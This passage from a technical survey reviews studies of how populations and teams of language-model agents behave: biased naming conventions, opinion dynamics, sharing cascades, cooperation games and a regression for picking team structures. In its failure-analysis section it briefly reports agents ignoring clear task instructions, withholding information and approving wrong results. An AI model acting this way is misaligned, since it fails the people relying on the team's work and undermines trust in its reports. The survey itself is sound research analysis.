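| Chose M against Q, then Q against M | 0.848 | 0.451 |
| Matched on Q, then chose Q against M | 0.936 | 0.841 |
| Matched on M twice | 0.999 | 0.989 |

The small difference in the first row is not statistically significant, even with 10,000 trials. But after two failures, the agent strongly favours M in one case and slightly avoids Q in the other. Its chance of choosing M, averaged over the eight most likely two-game histories, is 0.563. M then appears in more of the successful games, which makes agents choose it still more often, and the group drifts towards M.

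Testing a single agent can reveal the collective bias if the agent is given the kinds of memory it will have in the group. The numbers in the table come from a single agent tested this way, and they show the bias. Ashery and colleagues conclude that collective bias is "not easily deducible from analyzing isolated agents", which is right about agents with an empty memory.

The researchers also tried to overturn conventions by adding agents that always used the other letter. Earlier theory suggested that these agents would need to make up 10–40% of the group, and an experiment with people found a threshold of 25%. Among language-model agents, the threshold ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. Llama 3.1 groups that started out agreeing on the weaker letter abandoned it even without such agents. A designer who wants a convention to last therefore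 cannot rely on a single threshold for all groups.

### Replacing the language model with a table

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured the agent with every memory it could have. They limited the game to two words. Each remembered game then has four possible outcomes, so an agent that remembers up to five games has

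1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

possible memories. For each one, the researchers read off the probabilities that the language model assigns to the two words. The resulting table is the agent's policy. A simulation can look up each choice in the table instead of running the language model.

They checked part of one table against actual replies, with 1,000 trials for each of 64 memories. Four entries differed significantly at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about three. In three further comparisons, simulated groups closely matched groups of real language-model agents.

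Flint and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulated groups of 24 agents for each combination of four language models and eleven word pairs. They chose pairs that earlier work had linked to social bias, and found that interaction can change an agent's initial preference in three ways:

- It can amplify the preference. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and their groups chose "Mexican" more often than a single agent would.
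- It can create one. The same models were neutral between "White" and "African", but their groups favoured "African".
- It can reverse one. Single agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", and the groups favoured "gay".

Models whose agents seemed alike individually could also differ in groups. Single Qwen, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama agents had nearly the same initial leaning between "her" and "his". In groups of a single model, Qwen and Phi-4 agents favoured "her", while GPT-4o and Llama agents favoured "his".

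Group size also affects which word wins. A word that gets an early lead by luck often wins in a small group, but in a larger one the luck mostly averages out, and the way agents respond to their memories determines the winner. The share of GPT-4o groups that settled on "African" rose with group size from 62.6% to 72.0%, 98.1% and finally 100%. Beyond some size, every group that reaches agreement settles on the same word. This threshold was only two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of at least six.

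A test with 24 agents could therefore show a mild preference where 10,000 agents would choose the same word every time. The largest groups were simulated using the table because running a language model for that many agents was not feasible.

### The rate equation

Flint and colleagues also predicted the group with mean-field theory, which here means averaging over an agent's possible partners. They number the possible memories and write xₖ for the share of agents that have memory k. Their equation is

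dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j).

The left side is the rate at which the share of agents with memory k changes. The term −xₖ subtracts agents that had memory k before playing a game, because every game adds a new result to an agent's memory. The double sum adds agents that have memory k after a game. A randomly chosen agent has memory i with probability xᵢ, and its partner has memory j with probability xⱼ. The policy table determines Pₖ(i, j), the probability that the agent then ends up with memory k. For instance, if an agent picks "her" with probability 0.6 and its partner does so with probability 0.7, the agent will remember a match on "her" with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. An agent whose memory stays the same after a game is counted in both terms, so the two contributions cancel.

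The equation does not include the number of agents, so solving it takes the same work for a thousand agents as for a billion. However, it is exact only for an infinite group and ignores the chance effects that matter in small ones. It is a kind of coarse-graining, since it tracks the share of agents with each memory but not which agents they are. It follows these shares as they change, unlike a forecast that assumes a constant average, which failed for Kaneko's coupled units.

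The equation also shows where a group can settle. Suppose every agent remembers only games in which both players chose "her". If an agent with that memory never chooses "his", nothing will change, so full agreement on "her" is a fixed point. It is stable if a few dissenters would switch back to "her", and unstable if their number would grow. For most combinations of model and word pair, either only the favoured word was stable or both words were. When both are stable, the starting point determines which word wins. All agents start with an empty memory, so a large enough group always starts from the same point and reaches the same outcome.

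The equation can also predict that a group will fail to agree. For Llama with the pair "less" and "more", agreement on either word is unstable, and the equation predicts a lasting mixture of the two. In simulations, small Llama groups agreed on one of the words, but larger groups increasingly failed to.

### Agents that see the whole group

In the naming game, an agent sees only one partner at a time, whereas *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) studies agents that see everyone. Each agent starts with one of two arbitrary opinions. At each step, a randomly picked agent receives a list of all the others with their current opinions and then chooses its own.

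If N₊ of the N agents hold the first opinion and N₋ hold the second, the average opinion is m = (N₊ − N₋)/N. It runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when the group is evenly split. For nearly all the language models tested, the probability of choosing the first opinion followed the curve

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. When it is zero, agents choose at random, and the larger it is, the more reliably they follow the majority. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose agents sometimes went against a small majority.

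The same curve describes a simple model of a magnet, whose mathematics physicists already understood. If agents choose the first opinion with probability P(m), their choices average 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh(βm). The group can therefore settle only at a value m* that reproduces itself:

m* = tanh(βm*).

When m is small, tanh(βm) is close to βm, so a small majority grows if β is above 1 and shrinks if β is below 1. With β at 2, m settles at about 0.96, so about 98% of the agents agree.

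Complete agreement requires a larger β. In a unanimous group, an agent that updates its opinion dissents with probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents will have about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. This number falls below one when β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

For most models, the measured majority force also weakened as the group grew. Together, these two effects limit the size of group that can agree in a reasonable time. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size tested. When the researchers split a disagreeing group of 150 Llama agents by opinion and repeated the process, the subgroups stopped splitting once they were small enough.

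De Marzo and colleagues found that models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge could reach agreement in larger groups. The best models could do so in groups larger than about 200, the limit usually given for informal human groups. The trend is based on a handful of models released in 2024 or earlier, so it may not hold for newer ones.

Group size thus had opposite effects in the two experiments. Larger groups in the naming game usually still agreed, and their choice became more predictable, whereas larger groups of agents that saw everyone's opinion stopped agreeing. Predicting which effect to expect in a system of 1,000 agents therefore requires knowing what the agents see.

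### Cascades on a network

Agents on a social network usually see only the accounts they follow, and some follow many more than others. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) studied how a post spreads through such a network. They connected 1,000 agents, all running the small language model Mistral 7B, and had a few randomly chosen agents share a political post first. Each time another of an agent's contacts shared the post, the agent received a prompt stating that m of its k contacts supported it and asking whether to share it. An agent that declined was asked again when more of its contacts shared, but sharing could not be undone. The cascade ended when a round produced no new sharers.

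The response function f(m, k) is the probability that an agent shares the post on a single occasion when m of its k contacts have shared it. This probability depends on more than the fraction m/k. It was at most 0.01 when 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared the post, but between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had.

A fixed number of contacts does not explain the behaviour either. The table shows the point at which an agent becomes more likely than not to share, with the range across the four posts:

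| Contacts | Fraction that must have shared | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12–18 |

#### Repeated exposure

Because an agent may have several chances to share, the probability that it has shared by the end is higher than f(m, k). It has failed to share only if it declined every time, so the probability that it has shared after m of its contacts have done so is

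F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k)).

If an agent's chances of sharing are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on three successive occasions, the probability F that it shares at least once is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.685. This formula assumes each decision is independent of the earlier ones, which is true here because the agents do not remember them.

#### The self-consistency equation

To predict the whole cascade, Baumann and Starnini used an existing mean-field theory for networks. Suppose that we follow a random link to the agent at its end, and let q be the probability that this agent ends up sharing. Then

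q = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀) Σₖ wₖ A(k, q).

ρ₀ is the fraction of agents that had the post at the start. The remaining agents can share it only because of their contacts. The weight wₖ is the probability that a random link leads to an agent with k contacts. Well-connected agents are more likely to be reached this way because more links lead to them. A(k, q) is the average of F(m, k) over the possible values of m when each of the agent's other k − 1 contacts shares the post with probability q. We leave out the contact at the other end of the link because we want to know whether the post could have reached the agent by another route.

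The equation is called self-consistent because q appears on both sides. To solve it, one starts with q at zero, calculates the right side, substitutes the result for q, and repeats until q stops changing. A similar average over all k contacts then gives the final number of sharers.

A simplified network shows why some posts spread and others die out. If every agent has exactly three contacts and q is small, A(3, q) is about 2q × f(1, 3), because the post can arrive through either of two other contacts. For the post "Everybody should have the right to own a gun", f(1, 3) was 0.82, so each repetition multiplies a small q by about 1.64 and the cascade grows. For the other three posts, f(1, 3) was at most 0.23, so the factor was at most 0.46 and a small cascade soon fades. On the sparsest network that Baumann and Starnini tested, where agents had two contacts on average, the gun post was indeed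 the only one whose reach jumped, from under 2% of the agents at the start to about 73%.

### Why an average agent gives the wrong prediction

Using one average curve that depends only on the fraction m/k takes less work than measuring f(m, k) for every number of contacts. Baumann and Starnini tried this on three networks. Two had randomly placed links, with an average of two contacts per agent in one and five in the other. In the third, most agents had three to five contacts, but a few agents, called hubs, had up to 155.

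On the network with hubs, the average curve predicted that a tiny number of initial sharers would set off a cascade through the whole network. In the simulations with language-model agents, a cascade required 6–15% of the agents to share initially, depending on the post. The average gave every number of contacts equal weight, so agents with ten or more contacts accounted for 94% of the curve but 11% of the population. These agents share when a smaller fraction of their contacts have shared than other agents require. Weighting the average by how many agents have each number of contacts did not eliminate the error.

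For the gun post on the sparsest network, the average curve erred in the opposite direction, giving an agent a probability of only 0.45 of sharing when one of its three contacts had, instead of 0.82. In the simplified network above, this would lower the factor from 1.64 to 0.90, so the cascade would die out. On the actual network, the average curve failed to predict the large cascade. No single correction factor can fix the method, because it predicts too much spread in one case and too little in another. The error disappears only if every agent has the same number of contacts. It comes from differences between agents, unlike in Kaneko's system, where it comes from a shared fluctuation.

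A response measured in one large group, as in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, did no better. Baumann and Starnini gave every agent the response measured for an agent with 155 contacts. The post spread everywhere, even from the smallest starting group, when they matched the response by the fraction of contacts who had shared it, but hardly spread when they matched by the number.

With the full response function, both the equation and simulations using the measured probabilities came close to the cascades of real language-model agents. The simulations had to come close, as Baumann and Starnini acknowledge, because an agent sees only the post, m and k. The comparison is a harder test of the equation, which also assumes that the network has few short loops, such as two contacts of an agent who also follow each other. Real social networks have many such loops, and the equation is less accurate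 there. One post also spread slightly earlier than predicted, and on the two random networks its cascades were closer to the prediction from the average curve.

#### The cost of measuring

The researchers queried the language model 200 times for each combination of m and k, or about two million times per post. A single cascade on the network with hubs needs at most about 6,000 queries, because the 1,000 agents have about six contacts each and answer at most once per contact. Two million queries would therefore be enough for more than 300 direct runs. For a single network, simulating it directly may be better. The measurement is worthwhile for comparing many networks or starting points, since these need no further queries as long as no agent has more contacts than the measurement covers.

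Baumann and Starnini tested one small model with one prompt and four posts. Their agents have no memory and almost no individual character, and they do not see who shared the post or what anyone said about it. Adding any of these could make the response depend on more than m and k.

### Agents that exchange arguments

El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, studied agents that differ from one another and explain their opinions. They ran 9,600 communities of 32 agents, using four language models. Some communities answered mathematics problems with two possible answers, and others agreed or disagreed with political statements. Each agent had its own expertise or personal profile, and its links to others were friendly or unfriendly. In each of eight rounds, agents read short messages from their contacts, sorted into friendly and unfriendly, and revised their opinions.

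The researchers described this with a rule based on the Ising model of magnets. Each agent's opinion s is either +1 or −1. The probability that agent i holds opinion +1 in the next round is 1/(1 + e^(−h)), where

h = gᵢ + a × (sum of friendly contacts' opinions) + b × (sum of unfriendly contacts' opinions).

Here gᵢ is the agent's own leaning on the question, while a and b measure the influence of the two kinds of contact. (El and colleagues use three influence terms, which they note are equivalent to two.) For GPT-4o-mini on political statements, a was about 3.0 and b about −0.47. An agent with no leaning, whose only contact agrees with the statement, would therefore agree with probability 0.95 if that contact is friendly and 0.38 if not.

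El and colleagues fitted these numbers to some of the communities and tested the rule on held-out questions and networks, meaning ones they had not used for fitting. Most opinions stay the same from one round to the next, so a rule that always predicts no change would look accurate. To prevent this, they gave equal weight to changes and non-changes, and to both opinions. Guessing then scores about 50%. The table gives the range of scores across the four models and both kinds of question:

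| Prediction based on | One round ahead | All rounds, from the initial opinions |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 53–65% |
| Own leaning only | 45–60% | 45–60% |
| Own leaning and the group's average opinion | 54–73% | 56–68% |
| Own leaning and the actual links | 75–86% | 61–77% |

Knowing who is linked to whom helps a lot in predicting the next round. The benefit is smaller over all eight rounds, and in some cases it almost vanishes. For Gemma on mathematics problems, the full rule scored 68.4% and the group average 68.3%. The rule also worked about as well for mixed communities of 64 agents, half running GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek V4 Flash, so its success is not limited to small or old models.

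Some of the remaining error is unavoidable. El and colleagues ran every community four times with the same agents, question and links, and the outcomes often differed, as they did between the worlds of the Music Lab. The rule was better at predicting how often each kind of outcome would occur. Across five categories, such as communities that kept their initial majority and those that reversed it, its predicted shares were off by an average of about three percentage points for mathematics and five for politics.

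The fitted numbers may also explain why discussion affected the two kinds of question differently. On mathematics problems, contacts with the correct answer had more influence than those with the wrong one, and communities corrected mistakes more often than they introduced them. With no correct answer to guide them on political statements, communities of three of the four models drifted to the political right.

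El and colleagues fitted the rule to agents that were already interacting, so it does not quite predict the group from one agent. The rule also uses only the opinions behind the messages and ignores their content. The results are therefore a useful indication of how well a simple description can work when agents exchange text, but they do not show how much better a rule that also used the messages' content would do.

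### Strategies written as code

A language-model agent is also easier to study if it writes down its rule in advance. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to describe a strategy for a game and then translate it into a short program. They instructed the models to act either selfishly or for the good of the group. They collected 9,216 programs and had them play in groups of 4 to 256.

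One of the three games was a public goods game. In each round, a player either keeps one unit or contributes it to a common fund, which doubles and is then divided equally among all the players. If everyone contributes, each receives two units, compared with one if nobody does. But a player gets back only half of the unit it contributes in a group of four, and about 0.03 in a group of 64. The other two games involved preventing a disaster, which requires at least half of the players to contribute, and harvesting a resource that can run out.

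A single program's willingness to cooperate did not reliably predict how well its group did. Gemini's group-minded strategies were less cooperative than Claude's and GPT's, but in the public goods game its groups held up best as the share of selfish strategies rose, because its selfish strategies were unusually cooperative. In the harvesting game, Gemini did well in groups of four whatever the mix of selfish and group-minded strategies, but in groups of 64 it achieved only about half of the possible welfare even when every strategy was group-minded.

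Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who tend to copy the model and instruction of users with higher scores. The table gives the welfare after 2,000 generations, on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%):

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a resource | 91% | 15% |

In small groups, chance sometimes brings several cooperative strategies together, and others tend to copy them because they score well. This rarely happens in large groups, where selfish instructions took over in all three games. These results depend on how readily users imitate one another. They also don't account for communication or reputation, which might help groups cooperate, so Willis and colleagues present them as a sign of risk rather than a forecast.

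Each strategy is a fixed program, so people can read it, prove things about it or reject it before using it. The researchers tested every program against all 5,461 possible histories of a four-player game of up to seven rounds. They still ran the larger groups to find out what would happen, because the four-player tests do not cover the situations that arise among 256 players.

### Isolation and context

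The claim that group behaviour cannot be deduced from single agents conflicts less with these predictions than it seems to, because the agents were tested under different conditions. Ashery and colleagues were referring to agents tested alone with empty memories. Flint and colleagues also tested one agent at a time, but with every memory it could have in the group, and that was enough to predict which word a large group would choose. For large groups playing this game, the rate equation also makes it possible to predict the outcome without simulating each interaction, so their bias is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, even though an agent's first choice does not reveal it.

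The claim of predictability is almost empty for the simulations that look up each choice in a table. A table of how an agent responds to everything it could ever see is a complete copy of the agent, and it is no surprise that copies behave like originals. This is less true of the equations, which predict the outcome without running the group. They work only if a few numbers capture what the agents respond to, which might not have been the case.

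It will often be false, or at least impossible to check. With two words, an agent that remembers up to five games has 1,365 possible memories. With the ten letters of the original naming game, each game has 100 possible outcomes, so there are about 10 billion possible memories, far too many to test one by one. For agents that exchange free text, the number has no useful limit. Researchers have to guess which features of the situation matter, as El and colleagues did when they kept the opinions and dropped the arguments.

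Baumann and Starnini suggest adding features to the measurement one at a time until the predicted and simulated outcomes agree. This is sensible, but the designer has to run the population to know when to stop. A designer who has checked a response function this way can use it to compare many networks or starting points with little computation. If the agents then get a new language model or a longer memory, the designer has to measure them again, and probably has to run at least some groups to check whether the same features are still enough.

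## Teams of language-model agents: choosing a structure from measurements

Companies mostly use language-model agents to get work done, so whether a team will do a job better than a single agent matters more to them than which convention a group adopts. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran different kinds of team on the same tasks and fitted an equation meant to predict which kind would do best. They enlarged the study in April 2026, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it that year as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

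### Five structures

Kim and colleagues compared five ways of organising the work:

- Single: one agent does everything, alternating between reasoning and acting.
- Independent: three agents work without contact, and a final step joins their outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote.
- Centralised: an orchestrator, which is also an agent, divides the task among three others and checks what they return, for up to five rounds.
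- Decentralised: three agents debate for three rounds to reach a consensus.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the other agents, which can also send one another a limited number of messages.

They tested these on six benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Finance-Agent contains questions for a junior financial analyst, BrowseComp-Plus requires finding information across many websites, and PlanCraft requires crafting items in Minecraft. WorkBench covers office tasks such as managing email, SWE-bench Verified consists of real software faults to fix, and Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks. They ran nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the first four benchmarks and eight on the last two, whose results were added in the revision. With five structures for each model and benchmark, that makes 9 × 5 × 4 + 8 × 5 × 2 = 260 configurations.

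Every structure had the same tools and task instructions. Kim and colleagues also aimed to give every structure the same maximum number of iterations (rounds of reasoning and acting) by allowing the single agent more than each member of a team. But the limits they list don't look equal. They allowed at most 10 iterations for the single agent, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 for three debating agents, and 3 × 3 × 5 = 45 for three agents under an orchestrator. On average, a single agent took 7.2 turns, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3.

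### Large gains and large losses

The table shows how the average score of the best and worst teams compared with that of a single agent:

| Benchmark | Best team | Change | Worst team | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Centralised | +80.8% | Independent | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Decentralised | +9.2% | Independent | −35% |
| WorkBench | Decentralised | +5.6% | Independent | −11% |
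| Terminal-Bench | Independent | +2% | Centralised | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Hybrid | −2% | Independent | −15% |
| PlanCraft | Hybrid | −39.1% | Independent | −70.0% |

These are relative changes. On Finance-Agent, accuracy rose from 34.9% with one agent to 63.1% with a centralised team, and on PlanCraft it fell from 56.8% to 17.0% with an independent team.

The run records suggest why. To craft a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the item. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third did necessary work. A financial question, by contrast, may require searching news and company filings, which several agents can do at the same time.

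*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies of language-model teams, including this one, and classed this study's budgets as approximately matched. The audit counts a team's advantage as a gain from coordination only if the system it beat used at least as many resources. It rules out such a gain if a system without communication does as well using no more resources than the team. By this rule, the PlanCraft losses are convincing because the single agent won with fewer turns. The Finance-Agent gains are less convincing because a single agent might also have improved with more turns.

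Extra computation can raise accuracy a lot even when agents don't communicate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyses results from Choi and colleagues, who had five agents debate on 14 combinations of model and benchmark. Accuracy averaged 67.0% for a single run, 71.5% after debate, and 74.7% for a majority vote on the agents' answers before the debate. Kim and colleagues' independent teams don't vote, so their experiment leaves out this alternative, which takes less computation than debate.

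Most of Kim and colleagues' comparisons involve only three or four agents. In a smaller test with up to nine, teams running Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) tried 1 to 32 agents on eight web-development tasks. Text processed per agent was lowest with about eight agents, though the total kept growing as the teams got larger. That experiment measured resource use rather than the quality of the work, so it doesn't test Kim and colleagues' results.

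### What 17.2 times means

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, while central checking limits this to 4.4. On the original four benchmarks, a single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, centralised teams on 53.7%, and independent teams on 63.0%, which is 1.18 times the single-agent rate. The 17.2 figure therefore cannot mean that independent teams fail 17.2 times as often as a single agent, since that would put their failure rate above 900%.

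In the revision, Kim and colleagues explain that the larger figures measure the extra work caused by coordination failures, which they estimated from the text of the run records. For failed tasks, they give a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.3. Central checking may still be worthwhile, but the smaller ratio is the relevant one for deciding whether to trust a team's answers.

"Amplification" is also a slightly odd word for independent teams, because their agents exchange no messages and so cannot pass on mistakes. A mistake reaches the final output because nothing compares the three results.

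### The regression

The equation is a linear regression, which predicts a score by adding up measured quantities, each multiplied by a weight. The weights are the ones that come closest to reproducing the observed scores. Kim and colleagues used four kinds of predictor:

- the language model's capability, from an index of standard tests
- the number of agents
- two properties of the task, namely the number of tools and a single agent's accuracy
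- five measures of coordination, namely extra turns, messages per turn, similarity between the agents' outputs, success relative to the turns used, and error amplification

The equation also includes products of predictors, so that the effect of one can depend on another. It has 20 weights in all, and the part that concerns the size of a team is

score = … + 0.250b + 0.040a − 0.236ab + …

Here b is a single agent's accuracy and a is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Increasing a by one unit changes the predicted score by 0.040 − 0.236b. The change is zero when b is 0.17, an accuracy of about 45%. Adding agents should help below that accuracy and hurt above it.

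#### How firm is the 45% threshold?

The new benchmarks give the threshold some support. A single agent scored below 45% in nine of the sixteen combinations of model and benchmark, and at least one of the four teams beat it in all nine. Of the other seven, a team beat the single agent in only one, when GPT-5 agents debated on SWE-bench Verified. In 15 of the 16 combinations (94%), the threshold correctly predicted whether any team would beat the single agent.

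This test is somewhat generous to the rule, because the best of four teams has four chances to score well by luck. Each score also comes from only 20 tasks, so a single agent that does well by chance will make the teams look worse. The average of the four teams was higher than the single agent's score in six of the nine cases below 45%, and lower in all seven other cases.

The older benchmarks contain exceptions in both directions. On WorkBench, a single agent averaged 62.9%, but a decentralised team did slightly better. On BrowseComp-Plus, a single agent averaged only 31.8%, but independent teams did much worse.

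The exact figure of 45% is less certain than the general pattern. The 95% confidence interval for the weight 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. With the other weight held fixed, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average single-agent accuracy to 0.66 above it. The formula also leaves out the coordination measures, which change when a team replaces a single agent.

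Kim and colleagues call this saturation effect their most robust finding, but the evidence they cite is for a different weight. That weight, 0.250, remains significant under their stricter statistical tests, but it is positive and means only that tasks on which a single agent does well tend to be ones on which every structure does well. The threshold comes from the weight on ab, which has a p-value of 0.105 after allowing for results from the same benchmark being related, and 0.084 after correcting for the number of weights tested. Both are above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

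### What an R² of 0.373 means

R² compares an equation's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average score:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average).

Kim and colleagues cross-validated the equation by dividing the configurations into five groups, fitting it to four, predicting the fifth, and repeating this for each group. The R² was 0.373, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average. The squared errors are therefore 37.3% smaller than those from guessing the average, but the typical error is only about 21% smaller, since √(1 − 0.373) is about 0.79.

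Capability, tools and the number of agents account for most of this predictive power. An equation with only these three variables has four weights, counting the constant, and a cross-validated R² of 0.360. The full equation's other 16 weights add 0.013. Of the four equations that Kim and colleagues compare, the full one has the highest (worst) AIC, a measure that penalises extra weights.

#### Predictors that require a run

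A designer knows the number of tools and agents before running anything, and can look up a model's capability. Measuring a single agent's accuracy requires a trial of that agent alone. The coordination measures require running the teams, and one of these measures includes the success rate that the equation is supposed to predict.

Kim and colleagues suggest using the average values they measured for each structure. The designer then doesn't have to run a team first, but each structure gets the same five numbers for every task. Those numbers can't contain more information than the structure's name, and the designer has to assume they apply to the new task.

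Replacing the capability index with each model's average single-agent score on the six benchmarks raises R² to 0.413. To use this version, a designer with a newly released model would have to run it on all six benchmarks.

### Naming the best structure

The equation can work well for choosing a structure even when it predicts scores poorly, because the choice requires only the right order. If its predictions for all five structures were 20 percentage points too high, the ranking would still be correct. Kim and colleagues report that the equation's top-ranked structure was the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a model that uses only capability.

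These held-out configurations come from benchmarks the equation has already been fitted to. In the Google Research announcement *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu (2026) describe the result as 87% of "unseen tasks", a stronger claim than this test supports.

A fairer comparison would be with a simple rule that also uses what is known about the benchmark. The scores for individual models on the two added benchmarks allow a rough check. Always choosing a single agent gives the best score, or ties for it, in 6 of the 16 cases. Choosing a single agent when its accuracy is at least 45%, and an independent team otherwise, does so in 11 of 16, or 69%. This result somewhat overstates how well the rule works, because one would need to see the scores to know that independent teams were a good choice, but four of the rule's five misses were by a single task out of 20. With so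 few tasks, chance often decides which structure scores best, so even a very good equation could not reliably predict it.

The equation did worse with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on BrowseComp-Plus. It predicted that a hybrid team would be best for all three, and was wrong each time. A naive rule would be to use a decentralised team, because those had the highest average on this benchmark in the original results. A decentralised team was best for Gemini 3.0 Pro and tied for best for GPT-5.2, but was not the best for Gemini 3.0 Flash.

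The equation also did not predict the scores especially well. Its average error over the 15 combinations of model and structure was 7.7 percentage points, compared with 4.7 points for guessing 43% every time, roughly the average in the main study. The equation gave the three models identical predictions because they had the same capability index, but their single agents scored 45%, 36% and 34%.

### From four benchmarks to six

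The revision shows how much the equation depends on the tasks used to fit it:

| | 2025 version | April 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 180 | 260 |
| Benchmarks | 4 | 6 |
| Cross-validated R² | about 0.52 | 0.373 |
| Weight on capability squared | 0.256 | 0.000 |
| Weight on extra turns × tools | −0.141 | −0.033 |
| Best structure named | 87% | 87% |

In 2025, Kim and colleagues reported that returns accelerated as models became more capable, based on the weight for capability squared. That effect disappeared in the revision, which also corrected for the strong overlap between capability and its square. In the revision, the effect of extra turns on tasks with many tools was also no longer statistically significant.

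The earlier version also reported an R² of 0.89 for predicting a benchmark left out of the fitting. This was surprisingly high, since predicting a new benchmark should be harder than predicting new configurations on familiar ones. The revision instead presents the same kind of test as evidence that scores are hard to predict across different tasks.

Noise may explain some of the fall in R². With 20 tasks and a true success rate of 40%, chance produces a typical error of about 11 percentage points, which no equation can predict. Kim and colleagues also refitted the equation, so the comparison does not directly test the old weights on new tasks. Still, if the equation held for tasks in general, adding two benchmarks should not have changed it this much.

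More seriously, the 260 configurations cover only six benchmarks. Each benchmark has a different, fixed number of tools, so the apparent effect of tool count could come from any other difference between the benchmarks. Its p-value rises from below 0.001 to 0.172 when the analysis accounts for the grouping of configurations by benchmark. Testing more models on the same benchmarks would not help much, just as adding participants to one Music Lab world would reveal little about another. Applying the equation to a new kind of task is therefore risky, and a small trial of two or three structures on that task is probably a better guide.

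### Why teams fail

A score shows that a team did badly but not why. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes in traces, which are step-by-step records of teams at work. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that their early work covered 150 tasks in five frameworks (software packages for building teams) and that expert annotators identified 14 kinds of failure. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the larger collection has 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, labelled by a language model.

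The 14 kinds of failure fall into three groups. System design failures include ignoring the task's instructions. Failures of interaction, which Cemri and colleagues call inter-agent misalignment, include withholding information and not asking for clarification. Verification failures include stopping too early and approving a wrong result.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) attributes 32.3% of failures to interaction and the remaining 68% or so to system design and verification together. Ignoring the task's instructions accounts for 11.8% of failures, and withholding information for 0.8%. The paper presents these as shares of its own runs, but they appear to be Cemri and colleagues' figures, so they are not independent confirmation.

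Better specifications could not prevent all the system design failures, because some occur when an agent ignores clear instructions. Such failures are also not emergent in Altmann and colleagues' sense, which requires every agent to follow its own specification. Many failures of language-model teams may therefore have a simpler explanation than the deadlock of Altmann's two agents at the door.

Cemri and colleagues argue that better language models will not necessarily solve the problem, because even organisations of capable people can fail if their structure is bad (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026). But they also found that clearer roles and different ways of directing the agents were not enough.

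Newer models still show some of the same failures. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found incorrect verification in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful runs with Gemini 3 Flash. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. Because half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs also had this fault, its presence in a failed run does not show that it caused the failure.

The labels are also uncertain. Kim and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.88 for the taxonomy, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several language models the same teams' final answers along with the correct answers, and the models sometimes gave different reasons for a team's failure. The models did not see the full traces, which may have made the task harder.

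*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) is more optimistic about prediction. It suggests that a designer can tell which kind of failure is most likely from a team's specification alone, and describes three forecasting teams. In the first, agents that criticised one another's forecasts abandoned a correct minority view. In the second, agents working in sequence produced a confident forecast without checking the evidence they had received. The third team drifted towards a middle estimate, which did not clearly match any of the 14 kinds of failure. Three cases are too few to establish the claim, but predicting the kind of failure is a more modest goal than predicting a score, and it would let a designer add a suitable check before the first run.

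## Robots that build from a blueprint and swarms designed by search

Kim and colleagues had five ready-made team structures to choose from. The designer of a robot swarm often has no such list and must work out the robots' rules from a specification. Edmonds and Bryson proved that no method can do this for every specification. But when the number of possible rules is finite, a computer could in principle try them all, so the practical question is how long the search would take.

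### The cost of finding the best rules

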